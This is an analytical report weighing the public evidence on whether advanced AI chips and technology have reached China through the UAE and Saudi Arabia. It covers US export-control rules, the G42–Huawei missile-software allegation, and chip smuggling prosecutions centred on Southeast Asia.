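# Evidence on the diversion of AI chips and technology to China through Gulf states

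## What diversion means and which US controls apply

In export control, diversion means moving controlled goods, or the use of them, to a person or place that the export rules forbid. The goods here are advanced AI chips, which developers use to train and run large AI models. The American company Nvidia designs most of these chips. The United States has restricted their sale to China since October 2022 but has approved large sales to the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. US officials and analysts disagree about whether chips, computing power or know-how sold to these two Gulf states end up serving China. Restriction advocates, often called China hawks, want tighter limits on what the Gulf can buy. Partnership advocates think supplying the Gulf under security conditions serves US interests better than refusing.

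The public record does not settle whether AI chips and technology are reaching China through Gulf states. Prosecutors and reporters have described large-scale chip smuggling into China, mainly through Southeast Asia. The most serious public claim about the Gulf, which concerns technology more than chips, is an allegation based on intelligence that G42 passed technology to the Chinese company Huawei. G42 is an Abu Dhabi AI and cloud company chaired by the UAE's national security adviser, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed. There is much less public evidence of Gulf buyers shipping advanced chips on to China than of smuggling through Southeast Asia, though undetected smuggling would also leave little public evidence.

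### Physical diversion, remote access and technology transfer

In physical diversion, the chips themselves, usually mounted in servers, go on to China. *AI Chip Smuggling* (2026), a paper by the British think tank BISI, describes a March 2026 case in which US authorities arrested a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro Computer. They accused him and two colleagues of sending Nvidia-equipped servers to China through Taiwan and Southeast Asian intermediaries, using faked documents and dummy equipment to get past audits.

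With remote access, a Chinese developer uses chips without moving them. It rents time on a cluster in, say, Malaysia or Abu Dhabi, sends its data over the network and downloads the trained model. For years this was mostly lawful. The law firm Wiley, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), traces the position to January 2009, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls, advised that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to its regulations. BIS reaffirmed that view in 2014. A customer in Shanghai could therefore use a chip in a third country that nobody could send to Shanghai without a licence, and much of the Chinese use of American chips abroad was not diversion in the strict sense.

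BIS has since narrowed this opening. Its policy statement of 13 May 2025 warned that a supplier may need a licence if it has "knowledge" that its chips will be used to train a model for a Chinese-headquartered party and that the model will be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence (BIS, 2025). In November 2026, BIS added a licence requirement for chips bound for data centres that provide large amounts of computing power to Chinese-headquartered parties.

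Technology transfer means passing on software, designs or know-how, with or without hardware. Cadence Design Systems, an American company that sells chip-design software, pleaded guilty in July 2025 over sales of its tools to China's National University of Defense Technology between 2015 and 2021. The offence was selling the software to that customer, and it did not depend on exporting AI chips. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) puts the combined criminal and civil penalties at about $213 million.

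These channels leave different traces, so evidence for one is not evidence for another. If an inspector visits a data centre near Abu Dhabi and finds every server in its rack, with serial numbers matching the invoices, that is good evidence against physical diversion from the site, but not evidence about who logs in. Customer records and usage logs would help with remote access, but neither they nor the inspection would detect a design file sent by email. Estimates of total diversion can also cover only one channel. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, estimates that smugglers had moved computing power equal to 660,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The estimate covers only hardware physically moved into China, and excludes chips abroad that Chinese customers use through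 the cloud.

Evidence about one channel is relevant to another only because it affects whether a company can be trusted. An official who believes that G42 gave technology to Huawei has grounds to doubt G42's promises about chips, and that doubt may justify refusing a licence. But this is a prediction about the company's conduct and does not show that any chip has left Abu Dhabi.

### How a US export licence works

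An exporter first classifies its product against the Commerce Control List, a catalogue of goods, software and technology with civilian and military uses. Advanced AI chips and the computers that contain them have their own entries. The exporter then checks where the product is going, who will receive it and how they will use it. If any of these facts triggers a licence requirement, the exporter must apply to BIS before shipping.

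BIS judges license applications under a review policy that it announces in advance. Under a presumption of approval, it expects to approve an application unless it finds a reason not to. Under a presumption of denial, it expects to refuse, although the Congressional Research Service notes that BIS can still consider and approve individual cases. Case-by-case review falls between the two, and BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved certain chips bound for China itself into that category.

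A licence can also carry conditions. That revision, as published in the Federal Register, requires the recipient to check its customers rigorously enough to stop unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely. Outsiders know less about the conditions on sales to the Gulf. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain, a Saudi AI company, to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, provided they met "rigorous security and reporting requirements". Soliman (2026), in *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia*, supports the sales but asks the department to publish those requirements. Until it does, nobody outside the government and the companies can check whether the conditions address remote access or only where the hardware is.

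A sale to a third country can need US permission partly because US export regulations still apply after goods first leave the United States. The regulations cover re-export from one foreign country to another and transfer within a country, which BIS defines as a change in end use or end user. They also cover many goods made abroad, because the foreign direct product rule lets BIS control items that foreign factories produce with American technology, software or equipment. Most advanced AI chips are made in Taiwan, so the controls would miss a great deal without that rule.

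Exporters also need a licence to supply advanced chips to any company that is headquartered in China, or whose ultimate parent is, wherever the company itself operates. This requirement has been in force since 17 November 2023, and BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) restates it. A Chinese cloud company's subsidiary in Dubai therefore faces much the same licence requirement as its head office.

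BIS also keeps the Entity List, which names foreign organisations to which exporters may not send controlled US goods without a licence. It can list an organisation that it considers involved, or likely to become involved, in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy. In its May 2025 statement, BIS wrote that it may list foreign parties "even where no violation of the EAR [Export Administration Regulations] occurs". Commerce listed Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, in November 2026 (Pereira, 2026, *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban*). In September 2025 the Congressional Research Service observed that the list covered only the named parts of a firm and the named subsidiaries, so restructured or unlisted affiliates could keep buying.

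Liability depends heavily on what the exporter knew. A company cannot legally ignore warning signs on purpose, but if a buyer deceives it, it may have committed no offence. Chips can therefore reach China illegally even if neither the American firm that sold them nor the government that licensed the sale is guilty of anything.

### The rules as they touched the Gulf, 2022 to May 2025

In October 2022, BIS created new control entries for advanced computing chips and the computers containing them, and required a licence to send them to China. The stated aim was to slow China's military modernisation and surveillance. The requirement covered Nvidia's A100 and H100, so Nvidia made the A800 and H800 for the Chinese market, with slower links between chips that kept them just under the limits. A buyer in Riyadh or Abu Dhabi faced no new licence requirement merely because of its location.

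BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which took effect on 17 November 2023, extended the chip licence requirement to the A800 and H800 and to more destinations. The requirement now covered Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5 in BIS's regulations, except for certain allies. The UAE and Saudi Arabia were both in D:4. BIS said the wider scope was needed "to address diversion concerns" about these destinations and China. It adopted a presumption of approval for most of the newly covered countries, but a presumption of denial for buyers whose headquarters or ultimate parent was in China or another arms-embargoed country. Emirati and Saudi companies therefore needed a licence but could normally expect to get one.

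Restriction advocates can fairly cite this rule as proof that BIS was worried about third countries by 2023, but it is weak evidence about the Gulf. BIS reused existing country groups that it had drawn up for national security (D:1), missile proliferation (D:4) and arms embargoes (D:5). The rule contains no finding that an Emirati or Saudi buyer had diverted anything.

In October 2024 BIS made it easier to export to data centres abroad by widening its validated end-user programme, which lets exporters ship to pre-approved customers without a separate licence each time. On 15 January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS made the programme part of a much larger scheme, the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule sorted countries as follows.

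| Tier | Countries | Treatment of advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| I | The United States and 18 close partners | No licence needed |
| II | Most of the world, including the UAE and Saudi Arabia | Licence or approved data centre, with a cap on total computing power per company and country |
| III | China, Russia, North Korea and others | Presumption of denial |

Approved data centres in Tier II would have had a presumption of approval. The main change for the Gulf was the Diffusion Rule's cap, which would have limited total exports even to trusted buyers, who could in principle obtain any number of licences under the 2023 rule. BIS also set out to restrict Chinese access through third-country cloud services, and it imposed export controls on the unpublished weights (the learned numerical parameters) of the most advanced American models.

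The new requirements were due to start on 15 May 2025, but companies never had to comply with them. On 13 May, in BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule and told enforcement officials not to enforce it. It said the requirements would have stifled American innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". Neither reason was that the danger of diversion had passed, and BIS issued guidance the same day to help companies protect their supply chains against diversion.

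The older destination-based licence requirements for the Gulf remained in force after the May 2025 decision, so G42 and Humain still needed authorisation that November. Commerce did not lift the requirement for the UAE government, G42 and other approved companies until July 2026 (Freifeld, 2026, *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*). BIS formally removed most of the Diffusion Rule in November 2026.

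### What each kind of evidence can prove

A guilty plea is the strongest evidence that particular goods reached China, followed by an indictment, a documented press investigation, an official finding of risk, trade statistics and, last, an anonymous intelligence claim. This order can change with the quality of each item, so a detailed press investigation may be stronger evidence than a vague indictment.

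In a guilty plea, the defendant admits specific facts in court against his own interest, but the plea's scope is narrow. The plea in the case of the company Hao Global concerns 1,776 H100 chips that are believed to have reached China, according to Epoch AI's account of the deal. That is less than 1% of the roughly 282,000 H100-equivalents in the alleged diversion cases in Epoch AI's database.

Indictments cover far more hardware, in useful detail, but they are accusations, and their headline figures can exceed the amount that prosecutors explicitly say reached China. In the Super Micro case, the headline figure is $2.5 billion in servers sold to a front company. Epoch AI points out that the indictment explicitly places only $510 million worth in China, from shipments in April and May 2025, although other passages suggest that prosecutors think at least half of the total arrived there.

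Reporters can work in places where American investigators have no legal authority. In 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* found more than 70 distributors of banned chips on Chinese online marketplaces and contacted 25 of them; the *New York Times* found nearly 100 shops and spoke to 11. Such reporting is strong evidence that a market for banned chips exists inside China, but much weaker evidence of how the chips got there. Finding a server for sale in Shenzhen does not reveal which countries it passed through, so a count of sellers cannot establish whether chips came through the Gulf.

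*Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the Commerce Secretary found a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The finding is a legally significant judgement of risk, not proof that diversion took place. Partnership advocates may reasonably note that no Gulf state is on the list. BIS used the finding in a rule that extended licensing to countries outside the groups it already covered. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Morrison Foerster, the same rule restored the licence requirement for Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, so countries in those groups faced control whether or not they were among the five.

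Trade statistics show that goods moved between two customs territories, but a sudden jump in chip imports may reflect either smuggling or a new data centre. Direct export figures also miss sales through third markets, an omission the Congressional Research Service warns of in its figures for American chipmaking equipment sold to China. Import counts are more informative when compared with an inspection. Press reports say Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, while Nvidia catalogued about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The difference of about 50,000 needs explaining, but it doesn't show where the processors went, and Epoch AI allows that none may have been diverted to China.

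Epoch AI assumes that between 10% and 80% of diverted computing power has been discovered. That range is so wide that a country with no known cases might have little smuggling or just little scrutiny.

Anonymous intelligence claims are the hardest to weigh, and they matter most for the allegation about G42 and Huawei. Intelligence agencies may have intercepts or sources that reporters and customs officers could not get, so a claim can be correct even when no other public evidence supports it. But readers cannot see the intercepts or know how confident the analysts were and whether other agencies disagreed. The officials who pass on the claim may also want a particular export decision. A well-sourced report of this kind establishes that people inside the government held or circulated a belief, but readers would need the unreleased evidence to judge whether it is true.

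## G42's Chinese links and the alleged transfer to Huawei

Nobody seriously disputes that G42 did a lot of business with Chinese companies. Its executives have acknowledged using Chinese equipment, and corporate records show subsidiaries and investments in China. The dispute is over whether sensitive technology reached Chinese companies through those ties, and the public evidence that it did comes almost entirely from unnamed officials.

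### Company records and G42's own statements

Peng Xiao, G42's chief executive, was doing business in China before G42 existed. In late 2023 The Wire China, a news site that covers the Chinese economy, used corporate records and press releases to trace his business there back to 2015. That year Xiao, a former chief technology officer of the American software firm MicroStrategy, became head of Pegasus, a subsidiary of the Emirati surveillance company DarkMatter. Pegasus opened a Beijing subsidiary the same year with Xiao as executive director, though it is unclear what the subsidiary did. In 2017 Pegasus agreed with Huawei, the Chinese telecoms and computing company, to develop smart-city and public-safety technology together.

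Sheikh Tahnoon founded G42 in 2018, and it later opened subsidiaries in Shanghai and Beijing. Zhang Xiaoping, G42's chief investment officer, ran both. Zhang had been chief operating officer of Yitu, a Chinese AI company that the US government sanctioned in 2019 for allegedly aiding the surveillance of Uyghurs. The general manager of G42's Beijing subsidiary also held a post at the Beijing subsidiary of Pegasus, Xiao's earlier company.

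G42 also bought into Chinese companies. In 2019 it invested in HeyGears, a 3D-printing firm with Xiao as vice chairman, and in the online retailer Jollychic. In 2023 it set up a $10 billion fund called 42X and hired a former executive of the shopping platform JD.com to run the Shanghai office. The Wire China, citing the investment database PitchBook, reported that the fund took a $100 million stake in TikTok's owner, ByteDance, and invested in a JD.com subsidiary.

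G42 began working with BGI, a Chinese genomics company, during the Covid pandemic, when it announced a joint virus-detection laboratory. G42 also ran a vaccine trial with the Chinese drug maker Sinopharm. The Washington Institute, an American think tank that studies the Middle East, says G42 partnered with BGI again in March 2023, on a programme to sequence Emirati genomes. That month, BIS put several BGI subsidiaries on the Entity List because it saw a risk that their genetic data would contribute to Chinese government surveillance.

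*'We cannot work with both sides'* (Confino, 2023) reported that Huawei had supplied G42 with servers and other data-centre hardware. Talal Al Kaissi, a senior G42 executive, told the *New York Times* on the record that the company was working with Microsoft to replace a "legacy technology supplier, which included Chinese hardware".

These records show that G42 had staff, offices and partners in China through which it could have passed on technology, but none of the records shows G42 giving a Chinese partner anything that US rules controlled.

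### The warnings of 2023 and the House committee's letter

On 27 November 2023 the *New York Times* reported that US officials had been pressing G42 to cut its Chinese ties. According to Gordon (2023), in *The UAE's leading AI CEO addresses bombshell New York Times report*, the sources were government officials speaking on background, who disclosed that the CIA had produced a classified report on Xiao. The Decoder, a technology news site, summarised the article as saying that National Security Adviser Jake Sullivan had raised G42's work with Huawei and other Chinese companies directly with Sheikh Tahnoon. The officials feared that American technology could reach China through G42, and that Americans' genetic data could reach it through Covid tests that the UAE had donated. The published summaries of the article mention no particular chip, model or file that had reached China.

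Xiao responded at a conference in Abu Dhabi two days later. He said that he had not finished reading the article and that G42 kept its American partners' data safe. But he acknowledged that when data or models reach a client, "you don't have that type of control anymore". Any company that resells computing services or AI models faces this problem, and an American supplier would too.

In December Xiao told the *Financial Times* that G42 would phase out Huawei hardware and wind down its work with other Chinese partners that might worry Washington. "We cannot work with both sides," he said. He also gave the commercial reason that the Chinese companies were "not leaders in this domain".

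The promise did not satisfy the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2024). On 3 January its Republican chairman, Mike Gallagher, wrote to Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and asked her department to consider adding G42 and 13 subsidiaries and affiliates to the Entity List. If Commerce decided against listing any of them, he wanted an explanation by 2 February. Gallagher asserted that G42 worked extensively with China's military, intelligence services and state-owned companies. He warned that American hardware and software were "at significant risk for diversion" to G42's Chinese affiliates, and that Huawei might obtain advanced hardware or cloud computing through partners like G42.

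Gallagher's evidence was weaker than his opening claim. He referred to documents the committee had reviewed but did not reproduce them, and his footnotes cite mostly press reports, including the November *New York Times* article. For the Pegasus subsidiary, he relied on The Wire China. In much of the letter, he connects G42 to Chinese institutions only through one or two intermediaries. For example, G42's American research partner, Petuum, had received early investment from Tencent, a Chinese internet company that ran AI laboratories with Huawei. Such links may justify the investigation Gallagher asked for, but they cannot show that G42 transferred anything.

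G42 "categorically" denied any connection to the Chinese government or its military industry, and said that in advanced technologies it had followed a strategy since 2022 "not to engage with Chinese companies" (Cabral, 2024, *Abu Dhabi's G42 dismisses 'unfounded and irresponsible' report on alleged China ties*). This is hard to reconcile with the company's record. The ByteDance purchase and the renewed partnership with BGI both date from 2023, and G42 was still replacing Huawei hardware that December. G42 could reply that a financial stake in ByteDance is not a technology partnership and that replacing a data centre's equipment takes time, but its genome programme with BGI is harder to explain.

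Commerce never put G42 on the Entity List, although the Biden administration considered it, according to Il Foglio's *Trump lifts the ban on chip exports to the UAE* (2026).

### Microsoft's investment and its conditions

In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. The Biden administration had "largely orchestrated" the investment, according to Nover in *Biden, Microsoft, and the United Arab Emirates*. According to the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank that favours tighter limits, the administration held up the investment until G42 made several concessions, including a promise to remove Huawei's equipment from its networks (*New Tech Transfer Between UAE and China*, 2025). The agreement also included a binding security framework, which the companies drew up in consultation with the US and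 Emirati governments.

In June 2024, White House technology adviser Tarun Chhabra called the partnership a "positive development" because it replaced Huawei with Microsoft in a country where the United States has strong military and economic interests (Lim, 2024, *The White House explains why it liked Microsoft's investment*). Partnership advocates treated the deal as a precedent. Soliman (2024), in *China, the US, and the battle for Middle Eastern technology*, presented it as a new model that protects American technology while respecting what partner countries want.

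The deal gave Washington leverage that it had lacked in 2022, because G42 now had an American investor on its board and could lose a great deal by breaking its obligations. It is less clear how much the security terms could reveal. Replacing Huawei servers removes one way Chinese engineers might access a network, but would not stop an employee from sending software to Huawei.

### What became of the Chinese holdings

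In February 2024 G42 announced that its investment arm had sold all its holdings in Chinese companies, including its ByteDance shares. But in June Lim still described G42 as divesting its Chinese stakes, citing an April Bloomberg article, and in July Bloomberg reported that Lunate, an Abu Dhabi investment firm, was taking on G42's China fund.

*American National Security for Sale*, a staff report by Senate Banking Democrats on the Trump family's business with the UAE, cites the Bloomberg article as a sign that G42 tried to obscure its ties to Beijing by moving the holdings to another firm. The transfer alone does not prove this. Bloomberg had published the new owner's name, and a company that promises to give up its shares has to pass them to someone. But the holdings went to another Abu Dhabi investor, so G42 may have kept its promise while Emirati money stayed in the same Chinese companies.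 The transfer is less reassuring for anyone worried about Sheikh Tahnoon's wider business interests, or the UAE as a whole, than for someone worried only about G42.

No public audit of G42's break with China appears to exist. To verify it, an outsider would need the sale documents for the fund, an inventory of G42's data centres before and after the removal of Huawei equipment, and an account of what happened to the subsidiaries and research partnerships. US officials may have seen much of this. Chhabra's remarks and the chip approvals under the next administration suggest that they were satisfied with at least part of it. Their satisfaction is evidence, since they had access that journalists lacked, but both administrations also wanted the partnership to succeed.

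The Washington Institute welcomed the divestment in early 2024 but called for continuous monitoring. G42 had said it operated within "strict compliance and ethical boundaries" but had not specified them. The institute also noted that G42 was only one of the UAE's technological links with China. The Emirati telecoms company Etisalat had hired Huawei in 2019 to build 5G towers, and Emirati organisations announced several more deals with Huawei in 2023 and another in February 2024, the month of G42's announcement.

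### The missile allegation

According to the *Financial Times* on 25 October 2025, US intelligence agencies obtained information in 2022 that G42 had provided technology to Huawei and that China had used it to extend the range of the PL-15 and PL-17, two air-to-air missiles fired from fighter jets. Not all of the newspaper's sources addressed every part of this allegation. The counts below come from Middle East Eye's *UAE firm provided technology for China to upgrade missiles* and, for the first row, *THIS Muslim Country supplied India's biggest enemy technology* (2025), an article on the Indian news site India.com.

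| Point in the *Financial Times* account | People cited |
|---|---|
| Technology from G42 helped China improve long-range air-to-air missiles | Six |
| The technology went to Huawei | Two |
| China used it in the PL-15 and PL-17 | Two |
| It included software to optimise the missiles' flight | Two |

The same two people may have supplied several of these details. All six sources could also have been describing a single intelligence report, so the number of sources is not a reliable measure of how many independent observations there were. Nobody has published the underlying intelligence.

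Public accounts describe the technology only as flight software, and none identifies a product, a contract or a delivery date. Such software can extend a missile's range without a new rocket motor, for instance by choosing a path through thinner air, where the missile loses less speed, but nobody has said publicly that G42's software worked this way. G42 had expanded into satellite, geospatial and aeronautical technology, so it could plausibly have owned something useful for both civilian and military flight.

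There is no public figure for how much range the missiles gained. US officials believed the improvement would give Chinese pilots more time to target American aircraft in a war over Taiwan. But the missiles that G42's software allegedly improved already had an advantage. A former senior CIA expert on the Chinese military told the *Financial Times* that China had spent the 2010s building missiles, including these two, that "leapfrogged" their American equivalents in range, according to The Week's *UAE allegedly gave China the key PL-15 missile tech* (2025).

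The legality of the transfer depends partly on whether the technology was American, and some retellings claim more about this than the evidence supports. Senate Banking Democrats say G42 provided "U.S. technology", citing the *Financial Times*, but other accounts of the same article do not support that wording. Middle East Eye attributes the technology to G42 without saying it was American, and *Big Expose* (2025), a second India.com article, mentions only an American fear that the PL-15 might contain Western technology. If the software included controlled American code, sending it to Huawei could have broken US export rules. If it did not, and the rules on foreign-made products did not cover it either, the transfer may have strengthened China's air force without legally being diversion. Middle East Eye notes that the UAE may not have broken any law.

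Some officials who knew of the intelligence found it deeply troubling, while others were less concerned. They also disagreed about whether G42 had known that its technology would help the Chinese military. Huawei sells many civilian products, so a G42 manager could have sent it dual-use software without expecting it to end up in a missile. The public evidence does not show whether G42 expected a military use.

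Officials also disagreed about whether to offer the UAE closer cooperation on AI if it reduced its technological ties with China. The information had arrived while agencies were collecting other signs that the UAE was moving closer to China. "Intel was flashing red," one former official told the *Financial Times*. The administration chose to make the offer. It sent senior officials to tell Sheikh Tahnoon that his country had to choose between the United States and China for its AI industry, and Raimondo reportedly warned senior Emiratis that it was "one strike and you're out". The US government therefore already had the missile intelligence when it applied pressure in 2023 and set the Microsoft conditions.

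G42 rejected the story as "false and defamatory allegations" from sources "with questionable motive and intent". Its question about motive is reasonable, because the story appeared in the same month that Washington approved large chip sales to the UAE but left G42 out of the first licence. An official who opposed supplying G42 would have had a reason to speak up then. But officials with an agenda can pass on accurate intelligence, and G42 has not published evidence against the claim.

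Later references to the allegation rely on the same newspaper article, so they add no independent support. FDD called G42's involvement "unconfirmed" but still recommended that the administration consider suspending technology transfers to the UAE, alongside a stronger intelligence review. These positions are consistent because a government deciding whether to grant a licence does not need the proof that a criminal court would require, though it should say how much weight it gives an unproven claim.

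### Jonny Gannon's assignment

In July 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* published an account of the same period that is more favourable to G42. CIA Director William Burns had sent Jonny Gannon, an officer with more than two decades at the agency, to Abu Dhabi in 2023 to find out whether Washington could trust G42 and Sheikh Tahnoon with advanced American technology. Working under diplomatic cover at the US embassy, Gannon examined the company's leadership, technology partnerships and security practices. He also looked into Xiao and the extent of G42's past connections with Chinese technology and surveillance businesses, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Secret CIA mission reportedly boosted US-UAE AI cooperation*.

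Gannon's job then shifted to conveying to Emirati officials what Washington expected before it would let G42 have sensitive technology. G42 later replaced Chinese equipment and accepted more security requirements. Gannon and Sheikh Tahnoon had been in close contact for more than six months by June 2024, when they flew to Washington together on a private plane, according to Outlook India's *Who Is Sheikh Tahnoon Bin Zayed*. The Jerusalem Post reports that the operation ultimately helped ease suspicion of the company.

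Gannon probably saw more of G42 than any journalist has. The Journal's account is useful evidence that some Americans became less suspicious of the company after close contact, but weaker evidence that the suspicion had been wrong. Someone who tells a company how to meet a standard is well placed to see whether it improves, but he also gains a stake in its success. The CIA has not published his assessment, so outsiders cannot tell whether he verified the removal of Chinese equipment himself or relied on G42's word. The Jerusalem Post also reports no conclusion from him about the 2022 missile intelligence.

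Both newspaper accounts may be true. G42 may have given Huawei flight software in or before 2022 and then changed its behaviour under American pressure. The alleged transfer came before the promises of December 2023, so it does not show that G42 broke them. The allegation is also about software, and nobody has alleged that the transfer included sending AI chips to China or giving Huawei remote access to such chips.

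For restriction advocates, the allegation still counts against G42 because it concerns the company's willingness to help a Chinese partner with military connections. Partnership advocates can point out that the Biden administration knew about the intelligence and backed the Microsoft deal anyway. That suggests officials thought they could manage the risk, though not that they thought the intelligence was false. A transfer after December 2023 would be much more damaging to G42 because it would have broken the commitments that won the company access to American technology, but no public evidence of one has emerged.

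## Chip smuggling cases and the Gulf's place in them

The missile allegation against G42 is about software, not chips. Prosecutors and reporters who have traced AI chips towards China have mostly described front companies and brokers in the United States and Southeast Asia.

### Operation Gatekeeper

Operation Gatekeeper is smaller than the cases that followed it but better proved, because two defendants, Texas businessman Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty to smuggling and unlawful exports on 10 October 2025. Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025, according to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. More than $50 million from China helped pay for the scheme. The smugglers falsified shipping papers, and the chips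 went to mainland China, Hong Kong and other destinations that the department did not name.

The $160 million includes attempted exports, so less may have reached China. The plea deal covers 1,776 H100s believed to have arrived there. At about $25,000 each, the price implied by another H100 case in Epoch AI's database, they would be worth about $44 million. The rest of the $160 million may have been H200s, failed shipments or chips sent elsewhere.

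In December 2025 the department announced charges against two more men. Prosecutors accuse Fanyue Gong, who owns a technology company in New York, of conspiring to relabel chips in American warehouses and export them as generic computer parts. They accuse Benlin Yuan, who ran the US subsidiary of a Beijing IT company, of helping organise inspections of the mislabelled goods and discussing false explanations to give the authorities. Both men are presumed innocent.

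The complaint against Gong also alleges that the buyers claimed to be purchasing for American customers or customers in countries where no export licence was required. That may help explain why no Gulf buyer appears in the case. Exporters had needed a licence for the UAE and Saudi Arabia since November 2023, so inventing an Emirati customer would have prompted the review the smugglers wanted to avoid.

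### Super Micro and the suspected Thai link

The Super Micro case is about 15 times larger by headline value. In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people, including the company's co-founder Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and prosecutors did not charge the company, according to Gerut's *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (2026).

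The indictment centres on an unnamed Southeast Asian firm, "Company-1". Prosecutors allege that it ordered far more servers than it could store or use, and that brokers working with the defendants sent most of them on to China. Bloomberg Law's *US Said to Suspect Nvidia Chips Smuggled to Alibaba Via Thailand* (May 2026) described Company-1 as a Bangkok firm with a key role in Thailand's national AI programme, and reported that the US suspected the Chinese technology group Alibaba of being one of several end customers. Both claims came from people familiar with the matter, so they are weaker evidence than the indictment's account of the shipments.

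If the Thai identification is right, it weakens the argument that Gulf buyers such as G42 and Humain can be trusted because they are prominent national companies with a lot to lose. A firm at the centre of Thailand's AI plans would also have had a lot to lose. Partnership advocates can answer that Company-1 allegedly had nowhere to put the servers, which an inspector could discover more easily than a few missing racks at a large working data centre. But that is a better reason to inspect Gulf sites than to trust their owners.

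Southeast Asia also appears in smaller prosecutions. Gerut describes a Florida case in which prosecutors say a fake property company sent 400 of Nvidia's older A100 chips to China through Thailand and Malaysia. In another case, three people allegedly invented Thai customers to avoid the licence requirement for China. One company's compliance checks stopped a $170 million order for 750 servers. Faisal (2026), in *Four Federal Cases Trace $974 Million in Nvidia Chips to China*, found the same pattern in four federal cases filed between November 2025 and October 2026. In each, a front company bought the hardware, the paperwork named a buyer who never took delivery, and a Southeast Asian broker rerouted the goods.

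### Megaspeed

Megaspeed began as a spin-off from a Chinese gaming company and became one of Nvidia's largest customers in Southeast Asia. It is under suspicion mainly because its reported imports exceed Nvidia's count at its sites by roughly 50,000 processors. At manufacturers' prices, the missing hardware would be worth about $1.7 billion.

US investigators have been looking at Megaspeed since 2024. In November 2026 the Department of Justice (2026) and the Commerce Department took the unusual step of publishing an update on the case. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) sets out their timeline. Commerce opened the case after its own monitoring for chip diversion picked up suspicious activity, and in May 2025 it asked Nvidia for its Megaspeed sales records. The following month Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and BIS agents inspected the company with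 Singaporean police and interviewed its chief executive. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation. No charges had been reported by late November 2026.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators in December 2026 that Nvidia stopped the sales because Megaspeed had seemed reluctant to let it examine some of the boxes during inspections of Megaspeed's data centres (Mollman (2026), in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). This apparent reluctance makes the inventory gap more suspicious but does not show what was in the boxes. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says that it complies with US and local law.

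On 23 November 2026 BIS moved to put Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand on the Entity List, with a presumption that licence applications would be denied. It cited a "significant risk" that they were or would become involved in diverting advanced chips, but did not assert that they had diverted any. One of the seven, Apex Enterprise Solutions, is reportedly an Alibaba subsidiary. Alibaba said that Apex had never diverted restricted chips and that it would pursue all legal avenues.

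Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, questioned whether the listing would stop Megaspeed from buying chips. BIS had left out a footnote that often extends such bans to foreign-made goods, and most AI chips are foreign-made. BIS rejected his reading, and a Commerce official argued that existing rules covered all advanced chips shipped abroad, according to *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026).

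Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said that chips had been "routed through Singapore to other countries" and that his government could not investigate everything that happened there (*Jensen Huang returns to Nvidia as questions swirl about Megaspeed* (2026)). No one has publicly established whether any of Megaspeed's chips reached China or, if so, how many.

### Customs records and shipment data

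Researchers can also look for diversion in trade records without first identifying a suspect. Malaysia imported $2.74 billion of graphics processors in April 2025, 3,400% above the 2023 level, according to Taiwanese data reported in Tom's Hardware's *GPU imports to Malaysia surge by 3,400% in 2025*. Malaysia is a growing data-centre hub, so the increase does not by itself show that any processors went on to China. In March 2025 Malaysia's trade minister said the United States had asked his country to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips, so that servers would not "suddenly move to another ship" (Fortune (2025)).

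C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit that investigates illicit networks, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million in total, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. It also found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026. Most of the buyers had ties to the Chinese government and defence industry.

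The alleged Super Micro diversion was worth nearly 190 times as much as the 50 shipments combined. C4ADS counted only chips that the records mentioned explicitly, and a competent smuggler would keep them out of the paperwork, so its total is best read as a minimum. Its findings suggest more varied smuggling routes than the prosecutions do, since neither Vietnam nor India is prominent in the large American cases.

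### Evidence from the Gulf itself

Press reports in early 2025 named the UAE as a route for smuggling AI chips to China. They gave investigators a reason to look there, but later cases have not provided the supporting detail that now exists for Malaysia or Thailand. Public accounts of the prosecutions above do not mention a Gulf route, although Hsu's unnamed "other destinations" leave a small uncertainty. Epoch AI's report on 12 alleged diversion cases does not mention one either, but it gives no route for most of the cases. There could be a minor or sealed case involving a Gulf company, but no case as large as Super Micro or Megaspeed has become public there.

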